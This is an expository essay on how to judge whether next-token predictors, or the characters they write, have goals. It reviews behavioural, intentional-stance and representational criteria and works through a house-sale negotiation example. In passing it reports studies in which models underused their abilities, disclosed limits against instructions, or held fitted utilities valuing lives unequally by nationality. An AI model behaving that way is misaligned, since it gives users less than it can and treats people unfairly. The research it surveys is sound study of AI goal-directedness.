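# Criteria for attributing goals to next-token predictors

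## Text predictors, and what it would mean for one to have a goal

The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude begin as next-token predictors. A next-token predictor is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Such a network can continue a story for many pages while a character in it haggles or schemes to get something. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the network, the character or anything else involved has a goal, partly because they apply different tests. A person's aim is usually found together with the body that acts and the memory of what has happened. These can be separate in a text predictor, so it is less obvious where to look for a goal or what would count as finding one.

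### How a predictor writes

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define a language model as a conditional probability distribution over the next token, given the tokens so far. Write x for the text so far and y for a candidate next token, and the network is a function from x to p(y|x). To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to x and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the steps:

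p(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

*From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the simplest rule for choosing the next token, which always takes the most likely one, and the more common rule, which adjusts the distribution by a "temperature" τ before drawing from it. In effect, this adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A character can therefore look more single-minded at a low temperature without any change to the network.

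Nothing carries over between steps except what the text and the network's fixed weights already determine. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a dialogue system of the kind they discuss generates each answer to fit the earlier ones without having picked an object. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the system will sometimes name a different object that also fits the answers. They concede that the system could avoid this by writing its choice in a hidden note. If the text has not yet settled the system's aim, that aim may be undetermined in the same way.

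Training uses the same function but a different procedure. The network receives a passage from a real document, and the training program checks how much probability the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is −log p(actual next token | preceding text), so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) says this is repeated tens of trillions of times. Whatever the network predicts, the next token it receives is the one the human author wrote, so its predictions cannot change the passage.

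### Base models and assistants

A network with only this training is a base model. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine, because it continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions. For example, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper describes giving a small text predictor on her laptop a fragment about who was president in 1880. It continued in the style of a history textbook, with invented details about the man's career, but did not name him.

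Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example dialogues, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen the kinds of response that they or their graders prefer. A prompt alone can partly achieve this. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the older practice of giving a base model a transcript of helpful conversations and letting it write the next reply. A network used this way is still a pure predictor, and its helpfulness comes from the text it is continuing.

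Almost every system the public uses has been through post-training, as have most systems in published experiments. This makes it hard to use them as evidence about next-token prediction alone. The reinforcement learning used in post-training selects outputs for their results, which prediction training never does, so any goal an assistant has may have come from post-training rather than from the base model.

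### Objective, ability, description and goal

Four different things can pass for "the model's goal" in conversation.

One is the objective on which developers trained the network, which for a base model is low prediction error. That objective doesn't establish that the network has the goal of predicting the next token, or that prediction is all it does. Millière and Buckner call the second inference the redescription fallacy because it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. They add that it also ignores post-training. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same brain to take a vow of celibacy.

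The analogy also counts against the first inference. Some philosophers credit language models with pursuing accurate prediction; Millière and Buckner cite Dung (2024) as an example. But a network that pursued low prediction error could easily reduce it while writing a story by steering the story into repetitive, predictable text. Prediction training never rewarded such steering, because the training documents were fixed. Whether a trained network does this depends on the network and can't be inferred from its training objective.

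Being able to do something is different from having it as a goal. A chess engine set to lose on purpose, for example, still has the ability to win. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) criticize AI research for often equating goal-directedness with task performance. They instead measure how far a model uses the capabilities it has towards a given goal, and found that most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed in this sense. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly caution that a system that keeps missing a target may have the goal but lack the skill.

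A text can also describe goals. Marks and colleagues include a story completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's assistant. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David has been quietly pursuing the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. Anyone who follows the story will say that David wants the job. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to talk about characters this way, but much riskier to talk this way about the network that produced them.

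A printed novel also describes ambitions, but we don't attribute them to the paper. The network differs from the paper because it produces new actions for the characters. If a prompt puts David in a situation that no author ever wrote, the continuation will probably have him do something that serves his ambition. The remaining possibility, that something actually has a goal, is therefore worth taking seriously for a base model.

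### The house sale

Our running example is a base model that receives the opening of a story in which a skilled negotiator is selling a house and wants the highest price she can get. In the model's continuation, she opens high, mentions another interested party, gives ground in small steps and refuses a weak offer. If the same model, with the same weights, receives an opening whose central character is a buyer who wants to pay as little as possible, it writes a continuation in which the buyer finds faults in the roof and talks the price down. The example raises the question of who, if anyone, wanted a high price in the first story.

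The prediction objective does not favour good sales over poor ones. Training penalised the network for expecting a good sale when a story ended in a poor one. How determined the seller is therefore depends on what the opening makes likely. If a third of the stories that begin like this one end with the seller giving in, an accurate predictor at a temperature of 1 will write a seller who gives in about a third of the time.

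Researchers have tested closely similar cases, but only with post-trained models. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four OpenAI models bargain over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer's private valuation was $235,000 and the seller's was $225,000, and each model negotiated against itself 100 times. People in the same task settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint of the two valuations. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, the least the seller could accept. When playing the seller, three of the four models often disclosed their limit early, against instructions.

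This tilt toward low prices is not enough to infer a hidden preference for them, because the sellers may simply have been bad at selling. The tilt also depended on the prompt. When Shah and colleagues varied the two sides' bargaining power, GPT-4.1-nano often closed at or near the seller's best price of $235,000. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports a larger tournament of 15,000 negotiations, in which five frontier models each played buyer and seller against every model. Both studies confirm that one network can play both sides of a negotiation. Neither tested a base model, and post-training for agreeableness could account for some of the sellers' willingness to accept low prices.

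### Three criteria and three candidate owners

People apply three kinds of test to such a case. On the behavioural criterion, a system has a goal if its outputs reliably promote that goal across varied circumstances. On the intentional-stance criterion, it has a goal if treating it as a rational agent with that goal gives better predictions of its behaviour than rival descriptions do. On the representational criterion, it has a goal only if an internal state represents the outcome and directs the system's outputs towards it. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* similarly divides its inquiry into internal representations and dispositions to act.

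Each criterion applies to "a system", and several things in the house sale example could be that system. The network is the trained weights and the function they compute, which are the same for the seller's story and the buyer's. An instance is the network running on one particular text. The character is the seller, whose words and acts the network produces; many papers call this a "persona" or "simulacrum". *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) mentions further candidates from earlier work, including the wider software around a model and the lineage of models it belongs to, but the three above are enough for a base model telling a story.

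Researchers disagree about what, if anything, has goals when a language model produces text. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying simulator has any. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* attributes "quasi-desires" to something tied to a single conversation thread, while Keeling and Street's *What's it like to be a chat?* (2026) attributes desires to the character the model plays.

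### Looking inside: activations, probes and steering

The representational criterion needs evidence from inside the network, and three terms recur in it.

Activations are the numbers the network computes while turning the text into the distribution. Each layer produces a long list of them for every token. They change with the text, while the weights stay the same.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to extract information from those activations, such as whether the seller is close to her limit. If the probe succeeds on texts outside its training data, the activations carry that information. Millière and Buckner stress that the network may still not use it.

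Steering tests whether a model uses a particular direction v in its activations. Researchers add some multiple of v to the activations h, so that h becomes h + αv, and see how the output changes. If adding v makes the seller hold out longer, then v causally affects her behaviour.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, reports a small experiment with such tools. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 ten-sentence articles, without labels for author type. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's initial state to its average for A-type articles, a blunter intervention than adding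 a direction, it wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time.

This network had no post-training, so the result bears directly on next-token predictors. Training on prediction alone produced an internal state that tracked an author and controlled the output. Yet Andreas thought the network as a whole was clearly not an agent with something to communicate, because it contradicted itself from one article to the next. The hidden variable was also a set of beliefs and included no outcome for anyone to pursue.

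He also retells an older result that comes closer to an aim. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single unit that tracked sentiment. Its value predicted whether a review's rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing the unit at an extreme value set the tone of the generated reviews. An intention to praise is still far from a plan to sell a house, but a representational test would need the same sort of finding.

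### What depends on the answer

Post-training starts from a base model, so its effects depend on what that model already contains. If the base model contains only a large stock of characters, each with its own aims, then post-training mostly selects and refines one of them. Marks and colleagues defend roughly this view. But training a pleasant assistant might leave other goals in place if the network had any besides those of its characters.

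Marks and colleagues report one test that compares the two stages. They wrote a user message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and ended it just before the result. One task was a probability exercise that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and the other was a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The post-trained model completed the user's sentence with the result that led to the exercise 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 variants, while the base model typically gave the two results near-even odds. So this particular preference came from post-training. The test provides little evidence about other goals in the base model, because the tasks came from a list of what the post-trained assistant likes and dislikes.

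The answer also affects how well behaviour under one prompt predicts behaviour under another. A goal that belongs to the network should appear under other prompts too, while one that belongs to the seller may disappear when the role changes. That can happen partway through a text because, as Shanahan and colleagues point out, an ongoing conversation can overwrite the role set at its start. A tester who had watched the network play a thousand stubborn sellers would still have little idea what it would do as a buyer.

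## Behavioural tests: what the system reliably brings about

To apply the behavioural criterion, a tester picks a candidate goal in advance, varies the starting points and obstacles, and checks whether the system's outputs keep promoting that goal. The conditions are varied because a single success may be luck. For example, one good sale is weak evidence that a seller wants a high price, because the buyer may have been rich and careless. If she also gets a good price from a poor buyer, after a bad survey and with a deadline close, luck becomes a worse explanation.

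Let the system's policy, π(a|x), be the probability that it gives output a to input x. Let R measure how far the system achieves the goal, such as the sale price, and let E be a range of circumstances. The system passes if, in nearly all of E, its expected R is clearly higher than that of a baseline policy that ignores the goal. The tester has to choose R, E and the baseline, and the result can depend on any of these choices. For example, a thermostat passes easily if E contains only mild weather. Passing in hard cases is stronger evidence of a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which scores a system by how well a supposed goal predicts its actions, found that optimal behaviour scores lower when the task is easy.

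### Comparing behaviour with optimal behaviour

In some environments a tester can compute the best action in every situation and measure how far a system falls short. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a post-trained OpenAI model. The model moved one step at a time towards a goal square in a grid, and its prompt showed the whole grid. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from open floor to mazes. The model made fewer optimal moves as the grids got larger and more cluttered, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. Performance therefore depended on how hard the task was and not on incidental features of the layout, as the criterion requires.

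When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal square in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Perhaps this is because keys usually matter in stories and games. The aim of reaching the goal square explains most of the model's moves but not all of them, and a tester has to decide whether the rest are mistakes or signs of a second aim.

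This method works only once the tester has guessed a goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid the guess. They compare two ways in which a policy π₀ could have arisen: someone drew a reward function at random and found a policy that does well by it, or someone picked the actions at random. Their measure is the ratio of the two probabilities:

G(π₀) = P(π₀ | near-optimal for a random reward function) / P(π₀ | random actions)

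Nobody can check every reward function, so the test uses equal numbers of policies generated in each of the two ways and a classifier trained to tell them apart. G is p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that a policy came from the first group. A p of 0.8 gives a G of 4, while a p of 0.5 gives a G of 1, which is no evidence either way. In a stricter version, only a few moves earn any reward, so a policy that scores well usually has to work towards a distant reward.

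In artificial environments with ten states and four actions, the classifier's most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies it rated as goal-directed did so less often and kept more states within reach. Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2-7B on maths problems, penalising errors on every token in one and on a single random token per text in the other. A classifier that read the activations could tell the versions apart, even on a second set of maths problems. It could therefore detect how sparse the training signal had been, but this doesn't show that it could detect a goal, because neither version had to pursue anything in the text it wrote.

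### Allowing for what the system can do

To keep a lack of skill from counting as a lack of interest, Everitt and colleagues compare a model with what it could have achieved using its own abilities:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_π\*] − E[R_π₀])

Here π is the model's actual policy, π₀ is a random policy, and π\* is the best policy available to an agent with the model's capabilities. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, 0 means it did as well as chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance.

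The hard part is estimating π\*. Everitt and colleagues use tasks that break down into smaller ones and test each skill separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to measure one block. The researchers then simulate a builder that makes errors as large as the model's in that test and always stacks the two blocks it believes are tallest.

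Suppose there are four blocks. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. If a model measures blocks well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm, it scores (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. A second model measures less accurately, and its towers also average 16.2 cm, but it scores 1 because that is the best its measuring skill allows.

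The other tasks were to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as equal in height as possible, to build those towers while the environment sometimes scrambled an action or inserted a distracting Wikipedia passage, and to do all of this without knowing the heights. Everitt and colleagues tested eight post-trained chat models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

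Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, though even they seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. A model's skill at a task also did not always match its goal-directedness. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than the others when it was part of a larger one, which lowered its goal-directedness score.

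Long prompts don't fully explain the shortfall, because Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one by one in a single long conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its skills allowed. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which is some reason to think the score measures a lasting trait of each model rather than a quirk of one puzzle.

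The method assumes that a model uses more of its ability on the small tasks than on the large one. If it underperforms equally on both, the researchers will underestimate its ability and it will look fully goal-directed. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score is compatible with a strong commitment to some other goal. For example, Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to keep its answers short could work against careful measuring. A high score can also mislead because, as Arghal and colleagues note, a system with different aims might behave well because doing so serves them.

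### Fitting utilities to choices

Another approach is to offer a system many pairs of outcomes and look for a ranking in its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models which outcome in a pair each would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent.

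A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they fitted a random-utility model. This treats the utility of each outcome x as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best match the recorded choices, and the researchers check them against choices that they left out of the fit.

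The fit improved with model size. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time. A probe could also recover much of the ranking from the models' activations.

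Some of the rankings were disturbing. By the fitted utilities, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models had utilities more similar to each other's, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models were pre-trained on overlapping text. If so, some of the ranking might already exist in base models. But GPT-4o is a post-trained assistant, and developers have similar ideas of how an assistant should answer, so the similarity doesn't show whether the ranking comes from pre-training or post-training.

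These choices are limited evidence of a goal, because answering "A" doesn't bring A about. A film critic can rank 500 films consistently without trying to get any of them made.

### Whether preferred outcomes motivate better work

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether models will work for the outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman describe the same experiment more plainly in *Do LLMs Have Desires?* They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven post-trained models. The outcomes were policies or numbers of lives saved, sorted by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average.

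Zhou and Ackerman then entered each model in imaginary writing competitions, where it had to write an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical incident, or translate a passage from Chinese. They promised in the prompt that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. They then compared entries written for outcomes in the top third of the model's own ranking with entries written for outcomes in the bottom third, in 8,400 pairs. Three language models judged each pair without seeing the promised outcomes.

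The experiment also had to show that the models could do better work and that the judges would notice. Standard tests in science, maths and coding were no use for this because urging the models to try harder didn't raise their scores, but it did raise their scores on the writing tasks. The table gives the results, excluding ties.

| Prompt A | Prompt B | How often A's entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks high | Promises an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
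| Urges maximum effort | Doesn't urge effort | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises no outcome | 40.5% |

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from offering the model an outcome it preferred, whereas 25 showed one from urging it to make an effort. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models did no better work when the prize was saving 1,000 people than when there was no prize.

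A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes did change the models' work, although they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This is a reasonable answer, but Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, such as research into bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups. The outcomes that affected the work may therefore be the ones that post-training had already linked to a change in behaviour.

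The experiment also had no human comparison group. A conscientious translator who cares about pandas might do equally good work for every sponsor, so equal quality could reflect a professional norm rather than indifference. The results still show that a model's ranking in forced choices poorly predicts what it will work for, at least in these tasks.

Other evidence is mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models' answers to preference questions with their play in strategic games. The models gave more weight to the environment and to a partner's payoff in their answers than in their play. In a game about a shared resource, the weight they gave to the environment fell almost to zero. However, Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and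 refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A preference also affected what a post-trained model wrote when Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to complete a coin-flip story with the result that led to its preferred task. Preferences seem to carry over most easily to tasks where the model is still, in effect, choosing between options.

### When the question creates the preference

A forced choice can also make a preference look stronger than it is. Someone who barely cares which of two strangers receives a prize must still name one, and if the same slight preference decides every answer, the answers look like a strong preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' work on the value of lives in different countries, but allowed indifference as an answer. The original study's main findings did not replicate.

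Khan and colleagues also put survey questions to five chat models and changed only the format, either reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human responses to the same survey.

Mazeika and colleagues can reply that they averaged over both orders of each pair, and that an artefact of format would be unlikely to produce such consistent choices across hundreds of outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also found similar rankings of nationalities in more recent models. So the rankings are repeatable when the question stays the same. But the behavioural criterion requires a goal to persist across varied circumstances, and a preference that disappears when "neither" becomes an option does not persist across even a small change.

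### Any behaviour maximises something

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out a more general objection, made in 2018 by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so fitting a utility function to a system's behaviour doesn't show that the system is goal-directed.

The first premise, that any system maximises some utility function, is easy to prove. For any system, we can list what it does in each situation and define a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which it does exactly those things and 0 to every other history. The system maximises this function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. By the same construction, a seller who accepts the first offer she hears maximises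 a utility function that rewards accepting first offers.

Shah's argument is correct, and it rules out any test that lets the tester invent the goal after seeing the behaviour. It doesn't affect a test that names the goal first. If the named goal is to raise the price of a house, for example, most behaviour would fail. Xu and Rivera give the argument as a reason for using sparse reward functions, since a function that rewards only a few moves can't be tailored to every detail of the behaviour. The argument also largely doesn't apply to the utilities of Mazeika and colleagues, which cover a fixed list of outcomes rather than whole histories. Those utilities also have to predict choices that the researchers left out of the fit, a test that a model choosing at random would have failed.

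### Base models continue documents

All the language models in these tests of choices and tasks were post-trained, except in Xu and Rivera's experiment, which compared training signals. Giving the same tests to a base model would cause a further problem, because it continues the prompt as a document, and the continuation might be quite different from the requested choice or task.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, make this case about tests of reasoning. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern may continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. A program that reads only the first letter will record an error, even though the model has continued the textbook pattern quite well.

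Chan and colleagues also gave 13 base models thousands of short arguments in two forms. The valid form was "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the natural completion is "Sam made dinner". In the invalid form, the second sentence was "Sam made dinner", from which it doesn't follow that Ann had lunch. Most of the models tended to complete both forms by repeating the name that had appeared only once and the words that had followed it. These models would look logical if tested only on the valid arguments, and prone to a fallacy if tested only on the invalid ones. Chan and colleagues think both descriptions rest on the mistaken assumption that the models were trying to draw correct conclusions.

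The same mistake is possible with goals. Suppose a base model receives the tower task and writes a log in which the builder measures each block once and gives up. The model may be unable to do better, or it may not have the goal of building a tall tower. It may also have correctly predicted that logs like this one usually record a hasty builder. Everitt's formula separates skill from the use of skill, but it can't separate a careless builder from an accurate prediction of one. Likewise, a base model that answers "A" in a forced choice predicts the answer such a document would contain, which could be that of anyone who might plausibly have filled in the form.

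This also suggests another reading of Zhou and Ackerman's results. If a prompt describes a "world-class" essayist, a good predictor should write a better essay, because better essays tend to follow such descriptions. A line about pandas in the sponsor's small print is much weaker evidence of the essay's quality. A pure predictor with no desires could therefore produce much the same pattern, though this can't be the whole explanation, because their models were post-trained.

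Showing a base model several solved examples before the test makes it more likely that the continuation will be a real attempt. Chan and colleagues warn that the model may then copy the format or the mix of answers in the examples. To test for goals, it is better to write an opening that establishes who is acting, what she wants and how capable she is, and then check whether her actions in the continuation serve that aim. The result describes the character first, and further tests with other openings are needed to show whether it also describes the network.

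### The house sale under one prompt and under many

In the house sale example, the tester can keep the opening about the skilled negotiator and write the buyer's lines, leaving the model to write only the seller's. In different versions, the buyer offers too little, a survey finds damp, the rival bidder drops out, or the seller has to move by Friday. The tester samples many continuations of each version and compares the final prices with those of a baseline seller who accepts or refuses offers at random.

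If the model is good at writing negotiators, the seller will probably do better than the baseline in most versions and will change her tactics to suit the obstacle. She then passes the test for having a high price as a goal, within that range of circumstances. She need not succeed every time, because an accurate predictor will also write some sellers who give in, and the tester has to decide how many failures are too many.

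The result depends on the story's opening. Suppose the seller's stories end at a price $5,000 above the midpoint between the two sides' limits on average, and the buyer's stories, from the same network, end $5,000 below it on average. Across an equal mix of the two, the average price is the midpoint, so the network doesn't raise the price. By the behavioural criterion, the goal of raising the price therefore belongs to the seller rather than the network.

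When the post-trained GPT-4.1-mini bargained with itself, the median price was the seller's limit of $225,000. If the baseline is a random price between the two limits, which averages $230,000, and the median is used as the average price, then the seller's score on Everitt's formula is negative, as long as the model was capable of beating the baseline. The buyer's score is 1, because no deal could have been better for the buyer. The same network in the same conversations therefore gets opposite verdicts, depending on which side's goal the tester scores.

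A broader goal, such as "the central character gets what she wants", would cover both stories but not the tragedies that a base model also writes. Of these candidates, only "continue the text plausibly" is a goal that a base model promotes under every opening. Training selected the network for exactly that, so success is nearly guaranteed, and success doesn't show that the network would work around an obstacle to achieve the goal. A tester could instead propose a conditional goal, such as a high price in stories about sellers, a low one in stories about buyers, and so on for every kind of opening. With enough conditions, such a goal will fit anything the network writes, and Shah's objection applies in full.

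## The intentional stance: when treating the system as an agent predicts it best

The intentional-stance criterion counts only goals that predict a system better than rival descriptions do. It rules out a conditional goal with a clause for every kind of opening text, because such a goal is about as long as a list of what the network writes and nobody could use it to predict anything new.

### Three ways to predict a system

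The criterion comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting a system. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) describes them as follows. An observer taking the physical stance treats the system as a mechanism and uses the laws of physics to predict what it will do. An observer taking the design stance assumes that the system will do what its designer, or evolution, shaped it to do. An observer taking the intentional stance works out what the system ought to believe, given what it can perceive and what has happened to it, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, a dehydrated animal that can see a pool should walk towards it, unless it also believes that a predator is waiting there.

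The intentional stance is most useful when the physical and design stances are too slow or too vague. Someone playing against a chess computer can't work through its circuits, and knowing that it was built to play chess doesn't help much in predicting its next move. The player has to consider whether it wants to capture the bishop. These predictions are coarse because they leave open exactly how the system will pursue its goal.

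An observer can take all three stances toward the base model in the house sale. The closest equivalent of the physical stance is running the network, which gives the exact probability of every next token. But this is closer to watching the system than to predicting it, and the observer has to run the network again for each new opening. An observer who takes the design stance expects a plausible continuation of the story, while one who takes the intentional stance expects the seller to turn down a weak offer.

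Dennett added a rule of parsimony. We should take the intentional stance only where it gives predictive power we couldn't feasibly get otherwise, and attribute no more detail than the predictions need. We may treat a thermostat as wanting to keep something at a certain level, but not as having beliefs about rooms and boilers, because it can't tell those apart from other things. Similarly, if the seller's behaviour depends only on the size of the offers, we can say she wants a high price. To say she wants the money for her daughter's education, we would need behaviour that depends on the daughter.

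### From a useful description to a real goal

Interpretationism, which philosophers associate with Dennett and Donald Davidson, is a stronger thesis than the view that the intentional stance is a convenient way of talking. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines it roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. For Dennett, a true believer just is a system "whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy".

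A good explanation, in Lederman and Mahowald's sense, is simple enough compared with its rivals and predicts accurately enough in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. By this standard, a falling apple has no desire to reach the ground, because gravity is at least as simple an explanation and predicts better in other circumstances. A person buying coffee does have desires, because explaining the purchase by cell biology instead would be far more complicated without enough extra accuracy to make up for it.

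The seller passes a behavioural test if she reliably beats a baseline. The intentional stance also requires that attributing the goal to her predict her behaviour better than other explanations of the same success. If a simple rule such as "refuse two offers and take the third" predicts her just as well, there is no longer a reason to attribute the goal to her, even though she still beats the baseline.

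Dennett argues that goals attributed this way need not be arbitrary, even though the observer chooses the description, because the observer may be picking up a pattern that really is in the behaviour. Suppose a seller refuses 38 of 40 offers below $230,000 and accepts 19 of 20 above it. Someone who notices the threshold can describe all sixty decisions with one rule and three exceptions, instead of listing them, and can make a good bet on the next one. The threshold is a fact about the decisions, whether or not anybody notices it. Frankish, who follows Dennett here, allows that different observers may pick out different patterns in the same behaviour, all of them real.

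### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a device, by what it outputs for each input, with describing it as an agent, by the function it tries to maximise. Any system fits both kinds of description, and the paper calculates which is more probable given the system's behaviour.

A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Yet the network can play well without searching ahead, only by mapping a board position to a move. So "it only maps a text to probabilities" is no objection to calling a language model an agent.

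The calculation has three steps. Let x be the inputs the system received and y the outputs it gave.

1. List the possible device descriptions d, give each a prior weight w_d, and average the probabilities they assign to the behaviour: M_d(y|x) = Σ w_d · d(y|x).
2. List the possible goals u. For each one, work out the best action in every situation, and suppose that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Average over error rates and goals: M_g(y|x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y|x).
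3. Start with even odds between agent and device, and apply Bayes' rule: P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

In the most general version, a description's starting weight halves for every extra bit it takes to write down. A utility function invented to reward exactly what the system did therefore starts with almost no weight, because it has to contain a copy of the behaviour and so is very long.

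Suppose a tester collects ten decisions from several house-sale stories in which a seller accepts or refuses offers. The agent hypothesis is that she wants a high price and chooses correctly for that goal 90% of the time. The device hypothesis is that she follows a fixed rule, refusing the first two offers in any story and accepting the third, and deviates from it 10% of the time. Nine of the ten decisions fit the agent hypothesis and eight fit the rule. The probability of this record is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, under the agent hypothesis and 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0043, under the rule. The ratio is 9 to 1, so the probability that she is an agent rises from 50% to 90%.

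One of the ten decisions settled this, because the two hypotheses predicted different choices there. If they had predicted the same choice in all ten, the ratio would have stayed at 1 to 1, and a thousand more stories of the same kind wouldn't have helped. A better test is to have the buyer make an excellent first offer, which a seller who wants a high price should accept and a rule-follower will refuse.

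Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a marker moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the marker wanted to reach one of the balloons. The device hypotheses were rules that chose each move from the previous move and the kind of cell directly ahead. There are more than 10¹⁴ such rules, even without random slips. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each family assigned to each path. Lower scores are better, and a score lower by 1 means that the family gave the path about 2.7 times the probability.

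| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
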